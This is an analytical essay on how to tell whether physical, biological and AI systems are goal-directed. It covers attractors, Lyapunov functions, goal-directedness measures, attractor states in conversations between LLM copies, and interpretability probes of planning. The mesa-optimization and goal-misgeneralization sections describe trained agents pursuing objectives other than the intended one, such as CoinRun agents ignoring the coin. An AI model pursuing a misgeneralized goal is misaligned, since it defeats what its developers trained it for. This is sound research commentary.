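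Okasha sees two possible solutions. Goal-directed processes may share an internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. Or they may have in common only that they remind people of someone acting on purpose. He points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and give up, so much human behaviour is less persistent than a marble's. If we still count that behaviour as goal-directed, it is probably because of what goes on in people's heads.

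### Attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that only some attractors are goals, namely those far from equilibrium, which a system can maintain only with a continuing supply of energy or matter. A living cell has to keep taking in food, whereas a marble can lie at the bottom of a bowl forever without any supply. Within a basin of attraction, the system corrects deviations automatically, which explains plasticity and persistence without any influence from the future. Heylighen also argues that attractors of this kind tend to form by themselves in networks of chemical reactions, and that the first living things may have started this way.

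The restriction adds information that no Lyapunov function contains. The temperature of a cup of coffee in a 20-degree room can obey the same equation, T' = −(T − 20), as the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20. The two systems then have the same attractor and the same Lyapunov functions, but only the thermostat needs power.

Still, needing power does not seem to be enough. The whirlpool in a draining bath lasts only while water keeps flowing in, and Bedau uses it as an example of something with no interests of its own. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts goal-directed systems with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows, and requires that the system choose its direction or appear to. If appearing to choose is enough, whether a system is goal-directed depends partly on the observer.

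In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) object that Heylighen's restriction is too narrow. They study Lenia, a grid of cells whose values rise or fall depending on the cells around them. Some patterns hold together and glide across the grid. The researchers made parts of the grid invisible to the update rule and started four kinds of pattern in 360 directions in each of ten such environments. Three kinds tended to turn away from the invisible regions, although nobody had designed the rules to make them do so, and the fourth vanished when it met one.

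To find out why, they hid small patches of the patterns themselves. A gap on the right side made a pattern turn left, and a gap on the left made it turn right. The pattern usually recovered its shape, but it could end up with a different heading, because the attractor includes the same shape facing in every direction. Large turns followed only long recoveries in which the pattern was badly distorted and probably close to the edge of the basin of attraction.

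Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes it. Cool and colleagues would prefer a single scale, based on the shape of the basin and attractor, that covers the marble, the Lenia patterns and living things. They leave open whether basin shape alone can provide such a scale.

Their experiments show that an attractor can produce behaviour that looks like avoidance, but it is less clear that this behaviour is evidence of a goal. They suggest that the more basic goal is to preserve the pattern's shape, but the same data fit a goal of avoiding invisible regions, or a mechanical effect with no goal at all. Okasha describes a similar case in animals. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan them, but experiments found that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

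### Utility functions and surprise

A similar dispute concerns utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Some arguments about advanced AI start from theorems by which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this implies nothing about behaviour unless we restrict the utility function. If utility can depend on the whole history of the world, any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others.

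A common reply is to limit what utility may depend on. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. If utility depends only on what the agent owns, and more money is better, no utility function fits this behaviour. If utility can also depend on the trades themselves, the behaviour fits an agent that enjoys trading. Limiting utility to what the agent owns makes the claim informative, but this limit does not follow from the theorems. It needs a separate argument that the agent cares about what it owns and not about how it came to own it.

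Lyapunov functions already have this kind of restriction, because they depend only on the current state. A frictionless pendulum maximizes a utility function of Shah's sort, but it has no Lyapunov function that falls as it swings. The claim that a system lowers a function of its state is therefore stronger than the claim that it maximizes some utility function, and it can be false. If the function could also depend on time, the claim would be true of every system, because minus the time falls along every trajectory.

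The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle raises the same question for noisy systems. According to the principle, things that persist behave as if they were minimizing free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise that a system could in principle compute. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of a state's probability.

For a system with a stationary distribution, steady noise determines which function surprise is, so surprise depends on the noise as well as the forces. In a system such as the spiral sink, the noise-free part of the motion decreases surprise.

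The fall in surprise alone is therefore little evidence of aims. A state has low surprise because the system is often in it, so saying that the system seeks unsurprising states only says that it tends to be in the states it is often in. The full theory also interprets a system's internal states as a model of its surroundings. Beni and Friston (2024) use this to separate kinds of goal-directedness by the "temporal thickness" of the model, roughly how far it extends in time. An organism that models the effects its actions will have tomorrow can then differ in goal-directedness from one that only reacts, but the difference comes from the model rather than from the fall in surprise.

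### One target in many surroundings

We could give step 5 more content by accepting a function as an objective only if it has a short description. This excludes many contrived Lyapunov functions, including most of those we could define only by following the system's trajectories. But it doesn't exclude the marble's potential energy, which is just weight times height.

Changing the surroundings is a better test. The coffee and the room with the thermostat behave alike as long as the air around them is at 20 degrees. If it drops to 0, the coffee cools to 0. Suppose the thermostat responds 99 times as strongly to a deviation from 20 degrees as the room does to the air outside:

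T' = −(T − c) − 99(T − 20),

where c is the outside temperature. The room then settles at 19.8 degrees when c is 0 and at 19.9 when c is 10. For every c between 0 and 40, the function (T − 20)² falls until the temperature is within 0.2 degrees of 20. No single function does the same for the coffee, because its resting temperature is c itself.

The converse theorem gives a Lyapunov function for each value of c separately. It does not guarantee that one function will work, even approximately, for all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a claim such as "this system brings the room to about 20 degrees whatever the weather", but we can check that claim by experiment. Relatedly, the review of Flint's post describes agency as optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The review warns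 that without this condition, epidemics and runaway global warming would count as optimizers alongside AI, though they need very different remedies.

The marble passes a mild version of this test, since it rolls to the new lowest point if someone tilts the bowl. But a ridge in its way can stop it, because the system with the ridge has another attractor behind the ridge, with its own Lyapunov function. Flint's robot would lift the ball over the ridge. The test therefore makes optimization a matter of degree, as Flint wanted, but it measures the degree by the range of surroundings in which the system still reaches the same target.

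It can also separate targets that normally coincide. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about plankton that move up and down each day. Experimenters can use artificial light to show that the plankton follow the light level, even though the benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. We could not tell which of these the behaviour tracks just from seeing a stable attractor in the plankton's usual surroundings.

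Another option is to change the value of an outcome. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work Okasha describes, trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unattractive. If a rat stopped pressing, the action had depended on what it currently wanted; otherwise the action was a habit. Dickinson also required the animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the food, a requirement Okasha considers too strict.

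These tests make an inner representation of the goal more plausible without proving that there is one. A thermostat has a simple example in its dial, since turning the dial to 18 changes the target and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. (Whether neural networks contain anything similar is a question for experiments on their insides.)

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

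Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, we need to know what an agent with that goal would do. The method considers every level of success, because requiring the agent to be perfect would be too strict. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. In this simple case, that gives one model for each probability of going towards the cheese.

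The best model uses 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

while a coin toss has ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese makes no difference. Longer tasks allow higher scores, because each decision gives more evidence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a minus sign.

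The score can be low, so it is more informative than the mere existence of a utility function. But it does not solve the problem of the marble. Suppose we drop a marble on the left or right side of a bowl and treat its first movement, left or right, as a decision. It always moves towards the bottom, so with "reach the bottom" as the goal it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The method compares the goal's predictions with chance, but the relevant alternative for a marble is mechanics, which predicts the direction just as well and also gives the speed.

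An earlier approach comes closer to that comparison. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Orseau and co-authors used Bayesian inference in 2018 to estimate whether a system is an agent with a goal or "just a device". The answer depends on the prior probabilities of the goals and devices we consider.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of utility functions for the most predictive one, and the size of the class matters. If it includes every function of the situation and the action, it includes one that rewards the system for doing whatever it does, so every deterministic system, including Shah's twitching robot, gets the highest possible score.

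Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and a co-author proved something similar in 2024, when they formalized the intentional stance for systems with inputs and outputs. They interpret such a system by attributing to it a state that combines beliefs and desires, under which its behaviour is optimal. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. Such a description can specify a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic. Random behaviour can't be specified uniquely because an agent can toss a coin optimally only if it is indifferent between the results, and then any other way of choosing would be optimal too.

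Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their examples is a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none. All its movements are equally good, so its goal-directedness score is 0. They object that every behaviour is then equally goal-directed towards the cheese, which seems a weak objection because 0 is also the lowest possible score. But the example does show that the method cannot distinguish a mouse searching in vain from one that doesn't care about the cheese, the same problem as with the salmon.

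Their other objections are harder to answer. An observer has to decide whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and in a simple corridor all three predict the same movements. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which a causal diagram without loops cannot represent directly. Game-theoretic methods can, but they become very slow as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore regard a score as a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, and they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with several agents.

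The score depends on the model, but it is not arbitrary, because two observers who choose the same possible actions and candidate goal will get the same score from the mouse's behaviour. We can also reduce the ambiguity by putting cheese at one end of the corridor and bread at the other, since a mouse that only wants to end its hunger should often take the bread.

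## Which processes in an AI system converge?

An AI system involves at least four dynamical systems, although people speak of "the AI's objective" as if there were only one. These include training, which changes the network's weights; the computation inside the trained network; the loop of an agent and its environment; and the loop of a model that receives its own output. Each has its own state space, so a Lyapunov function for one is not defined on the states of another.

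| Process | State | Does the rule stay fixed? | How long does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights and the optimizer's running averages | Only if the step size and the source of data do | Until the budget runs out |
| Computation inside the network | The numbers that one layer passes to the next | Usually not, since each layer has its own weights | One pass through the layers |
| Agent and environment | The agent's memory and everything it acts on | Only if the description includes whatever else changes the environment | Until the task ends |
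| Model fed its own output | The text it receives | Yes, while the weights and instructions stay the same | As many rounds as someone chooses |

### Where the theorems apply

Training comes closest to the setting of the theorems, though it differs in having noise and large steps. But the loss can fall forever without the weights converging. For example, with a single weight w and the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is typical of classifiers, gradient flow increases w without limit, so the loss falls along every trajectory but there is no attractor. Weight decay can keep the weights bounded. Training also usually stops at a planned step, whereas the theorems concern all future time.

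A standard language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and then stops, so this computation has no long run in which it could converge. Some other designs repeat a step. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes Energy-Based Transformers, which compute an energy for each candidate prediction and improve the candidate by gradient descent on that energy. Such a network does descend a function, but the function differs for each input and is never the training loss.

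An agent that edits files and sends messages acts on a world that people also change. The set of possible states has no obvious bound, and many tasks end before any long-run behaviour could appear.

A model fed its own output seems simpler. If the text has a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible texts. A deterministic rule must then eventually repeat one and cycle, while a random rule with fixed probabilities ends up, with probability 1, in a set of texts that it never leaves, though this set may be enormous. Since such a loop must converge to something, the interesting questions are how small the set is and how soon the loop reaches it.

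Stability is also trivial here under the literal definition. If we choose δ smaller than one character, the only text within δ of a given text is that text itself, so every cycle of a deterministic loop counts as an attractor. An experiment therefore has to measure how large a change to the text a cycle withstands.

### A stable training run can produce an unstable model

Suppose a model with one weight *a* predicts the next number in a sequence as *a* times the current one, and we train it on a sequence that doubles at every step. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings *a* to 2, and (*a* − 2)² is a Lyapunov function for the training. If we then freeze *a* and feed each prediction back in as the next input, the rule is x⁺ = 2x, which diverges from every starting point except 0.

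If the training sequence had halved at every step instead, a would have converged to 0.5 and the loop to 0. Both training runs are stable, but only this second one produces a stable loop.

The loop can even switch from converging to diverging during training. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and the sequence doubles at each step. The model's outputs shrink to 0 if we freeze it before a reaches 1, and grow without bound if we freeze it after a passes 1. The loss falls smoothly throughout. To learn how the loop behaves, we need to find which weights training reached and study the loop with those weights.

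### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase English texts, then paraphrase the paraphrases, and so on for 15 rounds. The main experiment used 1,000 sentences. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions, so that each text resembled the one from two rounds before.

The measure of this is 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, as a fraction of the length. Exact repetition scores 1. A text and its direct paraphrase differed by about 0.68, which would be a score of about 0.32. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was weaker, scored 0.60, so the cycles are clear but approximate.

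The likely reason is that paraphrasing can be undone. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, and A is wording that the model already tends to produce. Over the rounds, the previous text did become easier for the models to reconstruct from the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous text, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle took three steps instead of two. That result fits this explanation, but no one would have expected it from calling the two-step cycle the model's goal.

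Wang and colleagues also tested the cycles by changing 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The alternation also persisted when they switched between four prompts at random or had four models take turns.

However, the score only compares each text with the one two rounds earlier, so it would stay high even if a disturbance made the model alternate between a new pair of versions. The tests therefore show that the model keeps alternating after a disturbance, but not that the text returns to the same two versions, which asymptotic stability would require.

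The procedure also contributed to the convergence. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one went on to the next round. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

### Conversations between copies of a model

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a kind of safety report published in May 2025, Anthropic described 200 conversations of 30 turns in which two copies of the model talked to each other without a task. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations ended in talk of cosmic unity, emojis or near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without being intentionally trained.

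Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the attractor to an AI repeatedly copying an image, with a slight bias in each copy that builds up. If every reply strengthened some tendency by 10 per cent, 30 replies would multiply it by about 17. A bias too small to notice in one reply could dominate the end of a conversation.

The evidence for stability is indirect. In automated tests where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of conversations still reached this state within 50 turns, so it can arise from very different starting points. A direct test would have been to interrupt a conversation already in this state, for instance with a question about tax law, and see whether it returned.

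Anthropic also tried letting the copies end the conversation. They stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before any bliss. If bliss had been the model's goal, we would expect the copies to keep going towards it. The model may have had a stronger preference for ending conversations politely, but then its behavior in conversations it can't leave is a poor guide to its preferences.

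Anthropic published a follow-up in April 2026, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The blissful ending occurred in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emojis (66 and 57 per cent of conversations, respectively). With Claude Mythos Preview, 55 per cent of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Reading this end state as a goal would imply that Mythos Preview was trying to keep failing to end the conversation. Anthropic observed a lack of direction across the models. Some pairs began by inventing a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns.

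Conversations between copies of other companies' models have their own typical endings. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start building things. In one conversation, they revised a "Growth Contract" that needed details neither copy could supply. One commenter on the post wondered whether such endings reveal preferences, since only the model is steering the conversation. Another replied that local habits could be enough to produce them, as when someone who is already full finishes the bowl of potato chips in front of them.

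*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines debates of up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The study converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the debates ended. When each model debated a copy of itself, the debates started in a shared region and then separated by model. The same pattern appeared when no sides were assigned, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions.

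The paper's main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the paper treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the models are separate. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spreads of both sets. The ratio is therefore always above 1, and even two models with identical sets of endpoints would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

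Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each one's endpoint moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5's endpoint moved 27 per cent of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano's moved 67 per cent. The endpoints also moved off the line between the two usual endpoints, by about 80 per cent of its length, so the pairs did not simply settle at a point between them.

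The partner is part of the system, so replacing it changes the rule and is not a perturbation under the definition of stability. Such a replacement shows that an endpoint depends on both models. To test stability, one could swap in a different partner for a few turns, then bring back the copy and see whether the debate returns to its usual region.

### A potential function for agents

Song and colleagues fitted a function to an agent's moves between states, rather than only observing its end states. In their agents, a language model repeatedly receives a state, such as a word or a formula, and produces the next one. Since the model receives only the current state, the sequence of states is a Markov chain.

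They tested whether the loop satisfies detailed balance, the condition that makes a chain reversible. If P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g, detailed balance means that there is a function V with

log(P(g|f)/P(f|g)) = V(f) − V(g)

for every pair of states that the agent can move between, in suitable units. This can fail, because it rules out any net circulation. Suppose the agent is twice as likely to go from A to B as from B to A, and three times as likely to go from B to C as from C to B. Then it must be six times as likely to go from A to C as from C to A.

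In the largest experiment, an agent that proposes formulas to fit data made 50,228 recorded moves between 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues chose V to make the moves as consistently downhill as possible, then compared the two sides of the equation and found a correlation of 0.92. The same procedure gave about 0 with scrambled moves and 0.97 with simulated moves that obey detailed balance exactly. Four tasks involving words or numbers gave correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Two control agents, whose states were meaningless strings of digits, gave 0.37 and 0.43.

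Detailed balance holds only approximately, but even that needs an explanation. The comparison covers a small part of the data because it needs moves in both directions between two formulas. The formula agent made such moves between 1,317 pairs of formulas, while another 18,935 pairs had moves in only one direction. For those, Song and colleagues could check only an inequality, which mostly held.

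V is not a Lyapunov function, because a Lyapunov function never rises. Song and colleagues found an explicit formula that approximates V, and among 9,769 of the more probable moves, its value fell in 70 per cent and rose in 26 per cent. In the long run V cannot keep falling even on average, because the share of time spent in each state stops changing. When detailed balance holds, V is the negative logarithm of that share, up to a constant. This is Friston's surprise again, so a tendency towards low V is as weak a sign of aims as a tendency towards low surprise.

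One of the word tasks suggests that convergence may have little to do with a goal. The model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and had to produce another. Song and colleagues started the loop from 100 different strings, some of them nonsense, and ran it for ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached ATTITUDE from 89 of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 99, typically within one or two steps. The loop has no memory beyond the current word, so changing the starting string tests how it responds to a perturbation.

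But every valid word meets the task's requirement equally well. ATTITUDE is a popular example of a word that adds up to 100, so the training text probably contains it often. Claude also stayed at ATTITUDE largely because it rarely found another valid word. In a separate set of 3,542 attempts from ATTITUDE, it found one only 62 times. Gemini mostly alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE, much like the models that paraphrased. If we changed the required sum to 99, neither word would be valid, and we could not work out from the old V which words would replace them.

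Song and colleagues suggest that V may reflect how far the model perceives a state to be from the goal. But the formula agent tended to move to formulas with low V even when they did not fit the data better, so V is not the error the agent was supposed to reduce. V might reflect the model's own idea of a good formula, or just which formulas are common in its training text. We cannot tell which from the moves alone, and Song and colleagues leave open how training shapes V.

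## Do AI systems represent the objective that their behaviour serves?

The code of a classical chess program contains a formula that scores positions, so anyone who reads it can see the program's objective. A trained neural network has no such formula to read. It may reach an outcome reliably because it represents that outcome and searches for ways to bring it about, or because training gave it patterns of behaviour that happen to lead there. These two kinds of network can behave identically. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms to distinguish them.

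### Training objective, behavioural objective and mesa-objective

The base objective is what training optimizes, such as the reward in a game. The behavioural objective is what the finished system appears to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour, although behaviour usually fits many rewards. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, which for them means that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. That internal objective is the mesa-objective, and a system that is not an optimizer in this sense does not have one.

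Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its mechanism, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. The cap has a behavioural objective, but only the trivial one that rewards it for doing whatever it does, which Hubinger and colleagues consider neither interesting nor useful.

For an agent whose behaviour converges, a Lyapunov function is a behavioural objective too, and only slightly less trivial. It shows that the agent converges and where, but not how. Suppose a corridor has ten squares, with a charger on square 10. One robot looks for the charger, compares the squares it could move to and picks the one closest to the charger. Another robot just steps right until something blocks it. A blob of honey creeps down the corridor's sloping floor. All three end up at square 10, and their distance to it falls all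 the way, so that distance is a Lyapunov function for all three. Only the robot that compares squares has a mesa-objective. If someone moves the charger to square 4, that robot goes there, while the other robot and the honey still go to square 10.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-objective to matter most when circumstances change. Once training is over, the base objective no longer affects what the system does. A mesa-optimizer works out its actions from its own objective, so it should go on pursuing that objective in new surroundings, even if it differs from the one used in training. Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully find its way to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues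 call the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem. (Outer alignment is the task of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.)

They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case much like the red doors. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In the training levels, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on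 to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. In the training levels, getting closer to the coin always meant getting closer to the right-hand end, so the reward could not favour one target over the other. The agent learned whichever target was easier to learn with this kind of network and training method.

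The success rate can be misleading here, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. With the coin in random places, the trained agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

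When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins elsewhere. A maze task in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese required more variety. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

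The behaviour fits the objective "go right", but the agent could also have been heading for the wall. To tell these objectives apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

However, the system's estimates of future reward did seem to favour the wall. The training method pairs a critic, which makes these estimates, with an actor, which chooses the moves. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and on 950 images from the game, a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. These estimates are the closest thing in this system to a written-down objective, but anyone who used them to predict the agent's behaviour would have expected it to stop at the wall, whereas the actor went right.

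Langosco and colleagues point out that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because a rule like "go right and jump over things" would explain the results without any search. A Lyapunov function can't show whether the agent is searching either, since the distance to the right-hand end falls whether it searches or follows such a rule.

### Plans in game-playing networks

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

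Even then, they may have found a plan, which specifies what to do next, rather than an objective, which determines which plans are worth having. Changing a network's plan only sends it along a different route, unlike turning a thermostat's dial, which gives the thermostat a new target.

The best evidence that AI systems represent plans comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In this version, the board has 64 squares, four boxes and four targets, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

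The agent's network keeps a separate set of 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. From the numbers for a single square, a probe could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did. Another probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these predictions formed connected paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

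The researchers then changed the plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, they added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. A similar change to a box's planned route worked 80.6 per cent of the time in the third layer, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. In the first layer the gap was smaller, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent.

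These plans clearly affect what the agent does. But Bush and colleagues did not probe for the aim of getting every box onto a target, and their interventions did not try to change it, since a trial counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle. The backward paths suggest that the network treats targets as places where plans should end. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search and an objective that guides it. Bush and colleagues found good evidence of the search, but the objective could be built into how the search works, with no separate representation to read or change.

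Earlier work on chess had found something similar. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied Leela, a strong chess network, on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. The network represented later moves of the correct solution, and replacing the activations on the squares where those moves would end had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. The study examined only one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

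Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead fails on puzzles that the network "forgets", or works normally and is then overruled. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A prior is roughly a tendency to prefer moves that usually turn out well. So someone who decoded a winning line from the network could still be wrong about what it will play. None of the chess studies decoded an objective such as winning the game.

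### Plans and goals in language models

Language models can also plan ahead. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible final word for the second line before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, Claude ended the line with a different word. The representation is part of a plan for one line. The aim of rhyming came from the request, and the experiment did not look for a representation of that aim inside the model.

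Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness itself. They reasoned that an agent needs more foresight when only a few states carry a reward, so a policy that does well under such sparse rewards is more goal-directed. To apply this to language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a loss that counted every token (a word or piece of a word) for some copies and just one random token per text for others. A classifier given the copies' activations learned to tell the two groups apart. It also worked on copies trained on a second set of problems, and it placed copies whose loss counted ten random tokens between the two groups.

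The classifier therefore detects a real difference, but perhaps not a difference in goals. If every token is equally likely to be picked, the average loss over the possible picks equals the ordinary loss per token. Both kinds of training then minimize the same expected loss, though one is noisier. Xu and Rivera did not decode any particular goal or test the effect of changing the models' activations.

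Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, argue that probes like this face a general problem because two systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. But the weights determine everything such a network does, so the probes failed to extract information that was there. This result is a reason for caution about comparing raw weights across many networks. It applies less to Bush and colleagues' method, which reads the activations of one agent and checks the reading by changing those activations.

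A goal can also depend on facts outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. A probe for "cheese" would find nothing, although cheese is what the mouse reliably gets. The difference matters only if the mouse meets something yellow that is not cheese. The red doors example has the same structure.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour with internal evidence in one system, the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square. It was given the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding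 to the task and not to superficial details.

The model also sometimes picked up keys it did not need. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it picked up the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer judging only by behaviour might conclude that it has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

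Inside the model, a probe recovered a blurred map of the grid. It identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and its best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position. Other probes predicted the model's next moves. After the model had finished reasoning in text, they got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, but the next five moves only a few per cent of the time. (Guessing would give 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent.)

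Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves in the real grid were right on the map that the probe decoded. They conclude that many failures come from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but some of this agreement would occur by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to any given square. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, with about 87 per cent optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map, so the decoded map is not quite the one that the model acts on.

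The attempt to change the model's behaviour gave weaker results than in Sokoban. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the map could be decoded with probes, did not change the model's moves. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only for the text of the grid itself or for the last token before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is close to showing it another grid, so this result does not single out a goal. The probes recovered the location of the goal square, which the prompt had supplied, but did not show what makes the model go there. No probe was used to look for the key.

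### Replaying an incident

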